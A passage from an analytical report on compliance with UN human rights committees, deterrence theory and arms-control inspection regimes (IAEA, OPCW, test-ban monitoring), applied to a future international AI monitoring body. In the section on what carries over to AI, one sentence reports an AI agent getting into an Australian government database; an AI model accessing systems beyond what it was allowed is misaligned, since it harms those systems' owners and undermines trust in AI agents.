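| All cases | 568 of 1,521 (37%) | 76 of 167 (46%) |

The committees have a higher overall compliance rate than the Court only because more than half of their cases were planned expulsions, which are easy to comply with, compared with about 1% of the Court's. For violations that had already happened, states complied with the Court more than twice as often as with the committees. Excluding Russia, which accounts for over half of the Court's judgments, raises these rates to 57% for the Court and 27% for the committees but hardly changes the ratio. Compliance rates for expulsions were nearly equal, but this comparison is less reliable because it includes only 14 judgments by the Court, which usually stops expulsions through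 interim measures instead.

To comply in an expulsion case, a government mostly has to refrain from something it was about to do. It issues a residence permit, pays some benefits and avoids a reputation for sending people to be tortured. Swedish law requires the authorities to grant the permit when an international body finds against an expulsion, unless there are exceptional reasons not to. Remedying past torture, by contrast, means admitting it and perhaps prosecuting police officers. A monitor of frontier AI might likewise secure more compliance if it could object before a company released a model, although a delayed release could cost the company far more than a residence permit costs a government.

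### What predicts compliance

Ullmann and von Staden found that states with a capable and independent civil service carried out remedies for individual victims more often and faster. They were substantially more likely to do so where civil society was also free to pressure the government. The states that complied most include Switzerland and Finland, but also Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia, so wealth alone cannot explain compliance.

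The legal scholar Vera Shikhelman had reached a related result in 2019 using data on the Human Rights Committee alone. She found that states that already respected human rights were the most likely to comply. Ullmann and von Staden (2020), in *Challenges and Pitfalls in Research on Compliance with the ‘Views’*, called her study a valuable first step but objected to parts of its theory and method, and she published a rejoinder. The two findings are compatible, because countries with good civil services also tend to treat people better, but this makes it hard to say whether the civil service or respect for rights matters more.

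Compliance also depends on how the remedy is worded. States carry out financial compensation less often than any other remedy the committees recommend, though it is the one they most readily provide under the regional systems. Ullmann argues that this is because most UN committees rarely name a sum. A finance ministry can pay a judgment for €20,000, but when a committee asks only for "adequate compensation", an official has to propose and defend a figure, usually without a national law specifying who should decide. In the Human Rights Committee's 2024 follow-up report, ten of the twelve recommendations in the category that covers compensation got a C, and none got an A.

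A Spanish case suggests he is right. Ángela González Carreño's estranged husband killed their daughter in 2003 during an unsupervised visit, after González Carreño had repeatedly asked the authorities for protection. In 2014 the women's rights committee recommended compensation in proportion to the harm, without naming an amount, and the government did not pay. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court held that the committee's decision was binding and set the compensation at €600,000. Because the court supplied both a figure and a legal obligation, however, the case doesn't show which of the two had been needed to get the government to pay.

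Follow-up is too slow to put much pressure on states. The Human Rights Committee issued one follow-up report in 2024 instead of two because of budget cuts, and it covered ten sets of Views. Of the 35 recommendations the Committee graded, 24 got a C and only three got an A. At the end of 2025, the committees together had 1,784 cases under follow-up.

### Following 100 petitions to a remedy

A rough calculation combines these rates, assuming that 100 newly registered petitions have the same outcomes as those the Human Rights Committee dealt with in 2023, a more ordinary year than 2024. The CCPR Centre's *Yearbook 2023* reports that the Committee disposed of 165 petitions that year, deciding 82 on the merits, declaring 32 inadmissible and discontinuing 51. The share of merits decisions that found a violation comes from the Centre's own, slightly smaller count. The last step assumes that Ullmann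 and von Staden's rates for eight committees up to 2019 still hold.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Petitions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | starting point | 100 |
| Not discontinued | 69% | 69 |
| Admissible | 72% of those | 50 |
| Violation found | 83% of those | 41 |
| State complies | 19% to 39% of those | 8 to 16 |

About one petition in ten therefore leads to a remedy. The Views take four years on average, and the state then takes more time to act on them. With the 98% violation rate of 2025 and early 2026, the last line becomes 9 to 19.

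This calculation probably understates how often filing helped the petitioner. The Committee sometimes discontinues a case because the government has already solved the problem, for instance by letting the petitioner stay in the country, and the calculation counts that as a failure. It also leaves out interim measures, which may protect someone from deportation for years even if they lose. On the other hand, it starts at registration, so it omits everyone whose complaint UN staff turned away.

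### A law repealed and a law kept

Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights activist in Tasmania, filed a petition in December 1991, as soon as Australia's acceptance of the procedure took effect. Tasmania still criminalized sex between men. The federal government told the Human Rights Committee that it agreed with Toonen, while Tasmania defended the law. In March 1994 the Committee found that the law violated his right to privacy and recommended repeal. The federal parliament passed an act protecting private sexual conduct between adults that December, and Tasmania repealed the law in 1997, after activists had relied on the act in the High Court.

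Toonen had almost everything in his favour. The remedy was precise and cost no money, campaigners were ready to use the Committee's Views, and the national government wanted to lose the case. The Views gave that government a reason to override Tasmania.

The Czech Republic has resisted a similar ruling for three decades. After communism fell, it returned confiscated property only to people who held Czech citizenship, which many refugees had lost. In 1995, in a case brought by Alina Simunek and others, the UN Human Rights Committee decided that the condition was discriminatory and recommended returning the property or paying compensation. It has repeated the finding in many later cases. A follow-up report by the Committee summarises the government's October 2021 answer in one of them. The authorities had translated the Views and published them on the justice ministry's website, but maintained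 their "long-term reserved position" on such cases.

The Czech Republic has a competent civil service and a free civil society, so by Ullmann and von Staden's findings it should comply fairly often. But returning property means taking it from present owners or paying for it, and the people who would benefit mostly live and vote abroad. Favourable institutions are evidently not enough when a remedy is expensive and has few supporters at home.

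### Do petitions matter mainly as precedents?

Many lawyers would consider the rate of one remedy in ten the wrong measure of what petitions achieve. In their view, a petition matters mostly because it settles what a vague treaty means, and courts and governments in other countries then apply that interpretation to people who never petitioned. The best example is Toonen's case, which the Delhi High Court cited in 2009 when it struck down India's ban on gay sex. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2013 but overturned the ban in 2018.

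Some supreme courts take the committees seriously. Norway's Supreme Court decided in 2008 that the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the Covenant deserves considerable weight. In 2021 it relied heavily on the Committee's earlier decisions about minority cultures when it ruled in favour of Sami reindeer herders and against the licences for two wind farms. Other courts give the committees' views much less weight. Ireland's Supreme Court called it "patently unacceptable" that a committee's views could prevail over a court's decision, and Germany's Constitutional Court holds that judges should address such views but need not agree with them. *Giving Due Consideration* likewise finds that national courts vary greatly in how they engage with the committees.

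Nobody has counted how often a precedent changes the outcome of a national case, so the argument that precedents influence national cases rests on selected successes. Repeated violations count against it. The Czech cases repeatedly raised the same question, and in 2024 the Committee found violations of free expression in 68 petitions from Belarus, grouped into four decisions. If precedents had much influence on the Belarusian authorities, the later petitions would not have been necessary.

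Schoner's research suggests that rulings can still have some effect in repressive states. She found that governments there reduced the most severe physical abuses immediately after the Human Rights Committee ruled against them, but not after a petition was filed or after the Committee found no violation. The improvement was short-lived and came from cases in which a civil society organisation had represented the victim. Governments have little control over when a ruling arrives, so timing is probably less of a problem for this result than for the studies of reporting. But the effect of a lasting precedent should also last, so this brief improvement looks more like a reaction to bad publicity.

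The argument from precedent is therefore strongest for countries with independent courts that are willing to read the committees' decisions. In those countries, one good ruling may well help more people than all the individual remedies combined. Precedent has helped very few people in Belarus, which withdrew from the petition procedure in February 2023.

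## Theory: why monitors without leverage stall

Neither Belarus nor the Czech Republic has faced serious consequences for defying the Human Rights Committee. Scholars disagree about how typical such open refusals are. Some think most broken treaty promises come from unclear rules and weak administration, which a monitor can help to fix without the power to punish. Others think governments keep the promises that demand little of them and break the rest unless somebody penalizes them for it.

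### Confusion or calculation

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the classic statement of the milder view, often called the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes assume that states usually try to keep their treaties, because ministries find it easier to follow an existing rule than to keep reassessing whether it is worth following, and because governments rarely sign treaties that do not suit them. They admit that no statistics could prove this assumption. They attribute noncompliance to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, or the time it takes to change a society. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. On this view, the remedies are clearer rules, money, training and persistent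 requests for an explanation.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only mean that a treaty required very little. They compared treaties to school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals but still make few mistakes because they switch to easier pieces. The SALT II arms treaty, for example, required little because it allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

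Downs and his co-authors focus on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as cuts deepen. They concede that some arms treaties around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but they suspect that the Soviet collapse had already removed much of the reason to cheat.

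Each theory fits some of the treaty bodies' failures.

| Failure | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive years late | Both | Some ministries lack staff, but able governments also know that nobody will read the report soon |
| States seldom pay compensation | Mainly unclear rules | Most committees do not name a sum |
| Governments refuse costly or unpopular remedies | Weak enforcement | The Czech Republic understands the Views and has the officials to carry them out |
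| Sessions fall to a lack of money | Weak enforcement | The largest debtors can afford their dues |

The enforcement theory also explains several of the successes, because they too required little of the states involved. The Netherlands abolished a sentence that its courts had never imposed, and Sweden can comply with a ruling against a deportation by issuing a residence permit.

However, the human rights treaties as a whole don't match the pattern Downs and his co-authors describe, because they demand a great deal and states comply poorly. Chayes and Chayes treat them as an extreme case of slow change, but concede that some governments joined without seriously intending to comply. Weak committees probably made such demanding treaties easy to sign.

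### When detection deters

A simple model shows what a monitor needs besides information. A government or company holds back from a violation if

p × q × C > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects the violation, q is the chance that detection has consequences, C is what those consequences cost the violator, and G is the gain from the violation. In the invented cases below, the gain is 10 and the consequences, if they come, cost 100.

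| Monitor | p | q | Expected cost | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitor, weak response | 20% | 5% | 1 | No |
| Perfect monitor, weak response | 100% | 5% | 5 | No |
| Weak monitor, likely response | 20% | 60% | 12 | Yes |
| Fair monitor, fair response | 50% | 30% | 15 | Yes |

If q, the probability that a detected violation is penalized, is 1%, moving from weak to perfect monitoring raises the expected penalty from 0.2 to 1, still well below the gain of 10. Because p, the probability of detection, cannot exceed 100%, monitoring can deter this violation only if q is above 10%. For a more tempting violation with a gain of 60, q would have to exceed 60% even if the monitor missed nothing.

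For the treaty bodies, q is close to zero if we count only what the committees can do themselves. It is higher in countries where a court, a parliament or a well-organised campaign can impose consequences on a government that ignores them. This may be why successful Views and recommendations so often had domestic support.

The strategist Fred Iklé made the same point about arms control in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Downs and colleagues cite it when discussing the naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s. Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

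Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check, and captains widely ignored the limits. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization began to require separate ballast tanks, which an official can inspect in port. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes stress that the new rule was easy to monitor. Downs and his co-authors point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Violations became easier to detect, more likely to draw a response and more costly to the operator at the same time, so the case cannot show which change mattered most.

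The model leaves out Chayes and Chayes's argument, made elsewhere, that likely discovery deters violations by reducing their benefits, whatever the prospect of sanctions. Suppose discovery removes 80% of the gain of 10. A would-be violator facing a perfect monitor then expects to gain 2 and lose 5, and holds back even though q is only 5%. This could apply to a secret weapons programme, because rivals who learn of it can prepare. It applies much less to torture, which the dictator in Hollyer and Rosendorff's model even wants the opposition to know about.

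Exposure can also backfire. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a working paper in which Stephen Chaudoin argues that news of a violation alerts the people who profit from it, who may then fight harder to preserve the violation. Property owners in the Czech Republic have reason to do so whenever the Committee repeats its finding.

### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) examined the US Congress's apparent failure to supervise government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which the overseer examines a sample of conduct on its own initiative, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up procedures for affected people to complain and responds when they do. Congress mostly relies on alarms. They thought this was rational rather than neglectful, because citizens and interest groups then do much of the work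 of looking for problems.

Individual petitions are almost pure fire alarms, because a committee can decide only the cases that somebody brings. Shadow reports are also fire alarms, though the committee's calendar largely determines when they get attention. Periodic reports are more like police patrols, because they are supposed to come at regular intervals whether or not anyone has complained. But the committee asks the government to describe what happened instead of going to look, as a police officer on patrol would. Of the ten treaty bodies, only the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture patrols in the full sense.

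Even in Washington, relying on outsiders to raise alarms has a known weakness. Bawn notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that these people are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so the overseer has to allow for their interests. Dutch and New Zealand officials made much the same complaint about shadow reports.

A larger difference is that Congress can respond to an alarm by rewriting an agency's mandate or cutting its budget, although it does not do so often. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) applies the idea to treaties and points out that international institutions have much less power over the countries that created them. A committee may therefore respond promptly to an accurate alarm and still leave the government free to continue as before.

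### Why other governments rarely press

Dai's article explains why governments set up inspections for nuclear material but usually settled for self-reporting on human rights. The choice depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a violation and whether those victims can easily tell what is happening and who is responsible.

| | Victims can easily detect violations | Victims cannot easily detect them |
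|---|---|---|
| Their governments want to protect them | Trade: companies notice and governments complain | Nuclear weapons: an international organisation inspects |
| Their governments do not reliably protect them | Human rights: victims and civil society groups report | Many environmental treaties: civil society groups investigate |

A torture victim knows about the violation, but the victim's own government committed it. Other governments lose little from it directly and, as Hicks notes in reviewing the research, can't retaliate in kind. A country can respond to an illegal tariff with a tariff of its own, but it gains nothing by mistreating its own prisoners because another country does.

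Some governments care about victims abroad, but Dai observes that a government that votes for a strong monitor also votes to let it into its own country. A government that cares more about avoiding that scrutiny than about foreign prisoners will prefer a weak committee. Even a fairly decent government acting in good faith could therefore keep the committees short of power.

Governments can add leverage from another field, such as trade. A 2005 study by Emilie Hafner-Burton, reported by Hicks, used case studies and data on 177 countries. It found that trade agreements with human rights conditions changed repressive behaviour more than softer human rights agreements did. This fits the deterrence model, because under these agreements repression can lead to a loss of trade benefits. Selection probably also explains part of the finding, because governments choose their trading partners and may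 refuse such conditions.

Organised groups can also make self-reporting work better. The International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, has worker and employer representatives on the committee that examines governments' reports. According to figures Dai cites, it had received more than 80% of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War. Dai thinks having people with independent knowledge on the committee discourages governments from misrepresenting their record. No treaty body gives civil society a comparable formal role.

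### Reviewers who depend on the reviewed

Congress pays the agencies it oversees, whereas the UN treaty bodies depend on the states they oversee. State parties elect most of the committee members whose job is to criticise them, and UN members approve and pay for the committees' meetings.

State control seems to do more damage through the budget than through elections. Members who want another term need governments' votes, which could be expected to make them timid, but the Human Rights Committee does not appear timid. It finds a violation in nearly every case it decides on the merits. A large contributor that withholds its dues, however, can force a committee to cancel sessions without objecting to any of its conclusions.

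Dependence on states is not a sufficient explanation, because the International Atomic Energy Agency also gets its money and authority from states, and its inspectors still visit nuclear sites. According to Dai, this is because a few powerful states want the inspections enough to pay most of the cost if necessary. Many governments sympathize with the committees, but none has been willing to make up for the missing American money. An AI monitoring body would therefore need, in addition to rules protecting its budget, at least a few rich members that expect to be worse off without it.

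### What carries over to AI

Governments have not concluded an international AI agreement with binding limits, so nobody has tested these theories on one. The human rights record can only make some predictions about AI more plausible than others. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through the closest case, a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other. Daley assumes, without arguing, that both governments would want such a deal.

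An AI monitor's main advantage is that violations can hurt other states. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, the victim was a government that could respond through diplomatic channels. If Dai is right, governments should be more willing to support checks on frontier AI than they have been to support checks on one another's prisons. They could also retaliate in kind, since a government that discovers a rival's forbidden training run can suspend its own limits. That option makes q considerably higher than in human rights, although using it may also end the agreement.

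Different AI promises would fall into different parts of Dai's table. If an AI agent damages a company's systems, the company may notice and complain to its government, as exporters do about tariffs. Complaints could therefore provide much of the monitoring for incidents, if the victim can tell whose agent was responsible. By the same reasoning, monitoring for secret training runs would require inspectors, because such runs leave nobody to complain.

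A government that AI could harm may still expect to win the race to build it. Daley argues that the leading country has little reason to join even a warning system if it expects its lead to become permanent. Such a lead would also weaken retaliation, since a threat to resume training next year would do little to deter a government that expects to be too far ahead to catch by then. The 21 countries that called for control in September 2026 have little ability to penalize the United States or China.

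Secrecy makes access harder to obtain for AI monitors than for most human rights monitors. A prison visit may embarrass a government, but it seldom reveals military secrets. According to Daley, the same data centre may serve a company's products, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector confirming that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute. Inspections were also a major point of dispute in nuclear test-ban talks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban, while the United States wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

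Fast change in AI strengthens the managerial explanation. Some AI companies and governments will break rules because the rules are out of date or nobody agrees what they mean. A limit on training compute is precise, but better methods can make it obsolete. If developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the limit was set. A broad ban on "dangerous" models would last longer but would invite the kind of argument Iran had with the Human Rights Committee. Chayes and Chayes describe a partial solution in environmental treaties, which often put technical details in an annex that members can change by vote.

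A government's goodwill may not be enough either. Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991 used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably as willing and able as any country to control such exports. Governments could similarly misjudge what their AI companies are doing. Training for regulators might then achieve more than a threat of sanctions, though it would not help if the government itself had ordered the violation.

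Timing also matters more for AI commitments than for human rights. A monitor that learns of a police beating a year late may still help prevent the next one. But a developer can copy a forbidden model soon after training it, and discovering the model later will not remove the copies. Detection without sanctions could deter secret training if it came early enough for rivals to respond, but a committee that waits for a periodic report would almost certainly be too late.

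Because there are few frontier developers, violations should be easier to detect, and governments may also find it easier to agree on demanding rules. Downs and colleagues note that the treaties with the deepest cooperation often have few members, but they are unsure whether large membership itself is what prevents deeper cooperation.

But small numbers leave much less room for error. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a speed limit, which still does some good if most drivers go ten miles an hour over it. Arms treaties have also survived serious violations. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in breach of its 1972 missile-defence treaty with the United States, and Washington kept the treaty while pressing Moscow until it agreed to remove the radar. The radar had not changed the military balance, but a single secretly trained model might change it.

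Finding somebody to impose consequences is also harder when the likely violators include the two most powerful states. Even if a monitor detected an American or Chinese violation with near certainty, there might be no government that wanted to act on it. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree, before anyone breaks the rules, on consequences ranging from closer inspection to a suspension of market access.

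## Comparison with bodies that inspect

Consequences agreed in advance are useful only if somebody can establish that a party broke the rules. The treaty bodies mostly depend on activists, journalists and petitioners for evidence of this. Some other international bodies, and one of the ten treaty bodies, collect evidence themselves by sending inspectors or installing instruments.

### Prison visits and the cost of access

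The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture may visit any place where a state party detains people, including police cells and psychiatric hospitals. A government consents to these visits when it ratifies the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture. It can postpone a visit in an emergency but cannot otherwise refuse one. Members may interview detainees in private, and the visits produce evidence that dialogue in Geneva does not. According to the *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025), members made eight visits in 2024, went to more than 170 places and spoke with over 3,800 people.

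The Subcommittee planned eight visits for 2025 as well, but the UN's cash crisis reduced these to four, to Serbia, Peru, New Zealand and Mozambique (UN Geneva, *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report*, 2026). The Council of Europe's similar committee, the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), made more visits in 2025 than ever before.

| Body and year | State parties | Visits | Average years between visits at that rate |
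|---|---|---|---|
| UN Subcommittee, 2024 | 94 | 8 | 12 |
| UN Subcommittee, 2025 | 96 | 4 | 24 |
| European committee, 2025 | 46 | 22 | 2 |

The two committees have similar powers, so most of the difference comes from money and the number of countries each covers. Even the European record depended partly on temporary funds. The CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) credits four of the 22 visits to a post-pandemic grant and a donation from Germany. A committee that reads reports can catch up later or meet online, but a joint statement published by Child Rights Connect points out that neither can replace a cancelled prison visit.

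The UN protocol also requires each party to set up its own inspection body, called a national preventive mechanism. These bodies can visit far more often than the Subcommittee's 25 international experts. But the Subcommittee's vice-chair complained in April 2026 that many parties were making no effort to create one.

Governments accept the visits partly because the findings stay confidential unless the government asks for publication. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had sent governments 95 reports, 58 of which were public. Confidentiality also removes most of the domestic pressure that made other committees' recommendations effective. The European committee visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021, but Russia kept the vast majority of the resulting reports secret and left the convention in 2025.

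In its report, the CPT considers that police in most European countries no longer beat suspects to extract confessions, though ill-treatment has begun to return in some places. Its visits may well have contributed to the improvement. But the committee is making this judgement itself, and Europe's courts and defence lawyers were also pressing for the change over the same decades.

### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

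*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The agency's main task is to check, through a four-part procedure, that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to bombs.

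1. The state declares its nuclear facilities and gives the agency their designs, so that inspectors know where material can enter and leave.
2. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports every change.
3. Inspectors visit, count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the accounts.
4. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anybody has moved it.

The third step resembles a stocktake:

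missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 547 kg, they have to work out whether imprecise scales and residue in the pipes can explain the missing 3 kg. The calculation is the same whether or not the plant's managers are honest.

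This gave the agency a precise picture of Iran's declared uranium. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The stock contained about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg as roughly enough for a weapon, so Iran had material for about ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

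### Iran after the inspectors left

Whistleblowers exposed Iran's earlier secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then confirmed it. UN Security Council sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which it limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) uses the case to show how much the IAEA depends on others, since it can investigate and report but cannot punish. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

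In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gives inspectors wider access to places the state has not declared as nuclear facilities. Since then the agency has been unable to check the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 its board of 35 governments found Iran in non-compliance. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cites uranium particles at undeclared sites, for which Iran had no credible explanation, and Iran's efforts to clean up such sites. The programme linked to these sites had ended in the early 2000s, so the evidence came very late.

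Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the preceding quarter.

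Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026, analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they could not tell what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to visit, and Iran answered that normal inspections were impossible while it remained under threat of attack.

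Iran's refusal is self-serving, but other governments will have noticed that the bombs hit facilities Iran had declared. A country that gave an inspector the locations of its most valuable data centres would have to consider the risk that they could be attacked too.

The Iranian case shows both a strength and a weakness of inspection. When a government stops reporting to a human rights committee, the committee usually has no measured baseline. The IAEA can state how much enriched uranium Iran had, its enrichment level and the date on which the agency lost track of it. These records make Iran's refusal to cooperate conspicuous, but they have not ended it. In June 2026 the IAEA's board criticised Iran again, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, but set no date for the formal report to the Security Council that its 2025 resolution had foreseen.

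### The reactor Syria did not declare

Cameras and accounts can cover only the places inspectors know about. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that Syria had never declared, and the IAEA learned what it was from other governments. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had cleared away the ruins. They found uranium particles. Bashar al-Assad's government denied everything and obstructed the investigation. The agency's board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, but the Security Council took no action.

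Rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024. In July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about tonnes of nuclear material it had discovered, and it let inspectors excavate the bombed site (Davenport (2026), *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The inspectors confirmed that the building had been a reactor and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 of them already in fuel rods (Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The agency's head said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor (2026), *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

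The agency's suspicions were correct, but it took 19 years and a change of government to prove them. Inspections of declared sites did not stop the project, but they probably made cheating harder, because Syria had to build a secret fuel plant as well as a secret reactor. Similarly, an AI monitor with excellent access to declared data centres could miss one that a government built secretly elsewhere.

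### An inspection power that states do not use

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses undeclared sites by letting any party demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends a team, giving the accused state as little as 12 hours' notice before it arrives. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment, log off computers and take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter.

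On paper, the right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is about the strongest inspection right in any global treaty. No state used it in the convention's first 24 years. Successive review conferences have asked OPCW staff to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025).

Some of the silence may be a good sign, if the threat of inspection deterred cheating or persuaded governments to answer questions privately. That explanation does not fit Syria well. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and its programme seemed to be gone by 2016. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting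 a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

A government that requests an inspection must publicly accuse another state, may have to reveal intelligence, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors think states tend not to use their right to request one when the suspected state has a powerful protector. Russia protected Syria, blocking stricter measures in the Security Council after OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. As in the nuclear case, the remaining evidence emerged under the new government. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's officials had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical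 Weapons*, 2026).

The OPCW has done much better with weapons that governments declared. States finished destroying these in 2023, more than 72,000 tonnes in all, under its supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. That is a larger and more certain achievement than anything in the treaty bodies' record. But most of those governments had already decided to give the weapons up, and the inspectors contributed by letting each of them see that the others were doing the same.

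### Instruments that need no accusation

Monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 depends much less on anybody's courage. Its network, planned to have 337 facilities worldwide, continuously monitors the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. North Korea never joined the treaty, but stations in other countries detected all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. No government had to request a measurement.

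The network operates even though the treaty is not in force. The United States and China have signed it but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, nobody can use its on-site inspections, which would need 30 votes in a 51-member council. The scientists can therefore report that something exploded but cannot inspect the site. A nuclear test is also unusually hard to hide, because it shakes the earth far beyond the country that conducts it.

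The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is at the other extreme, with no inspectors, instruments or compulsory declarations. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official text, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention only let them complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

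Inspectors might not have found everything, since a fermenter can make vaccine one month and a biological agent the next. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that states accept verification most readily when a weapon looks different from civilian equipment and is kept apart from it. Missiles in silos meet both conditions, while biotechnology meets neither. Talks on a verification protocol for the convention collapsed in 2001 amid disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Still, Moscow was able to maintain its crude lie about contaminated meat for about 13 years because nobody had a right to inspect.

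### Reviews that banks take seriously

A monitor can also get results without surprise inspections if an adverse finding costs the country money. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other governments read a country's laws and then spend about two weeks there questioning officials and banks. This process is closer to a treaty-body review with a country visit added than to an arms inspection.

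The larger difference is that the Task Force then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which leads foreign banks to treat customers there as riskier. The banks ask for more documents, charge more or stop doing business with them. The political scientist Julia Morse found in research published in 2019 that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted countries, and that market pressure was an important reason. In the deterrence model, listing makes detection more likely to have consequences, because thousands of banks react without a Security Council vote.

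However, passing a law is much easier than stopping the money, and some governments have used such laws to harass charities and critics. The method also works best against countries that need foreign finance more than foreign banks need them. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members did not agree to blacklist such a large economy. Blacklisting the United States or China would be even harder.

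### What the treaty databases show

These cases are famous partly because they went wrong. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms control agreements that allows a broader comparison. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. Two teams analysed 99 verification mechanisms in agreements from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues count 31 in *Who Watches?*.

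| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international or other outside body inspects | 5% | 47% |

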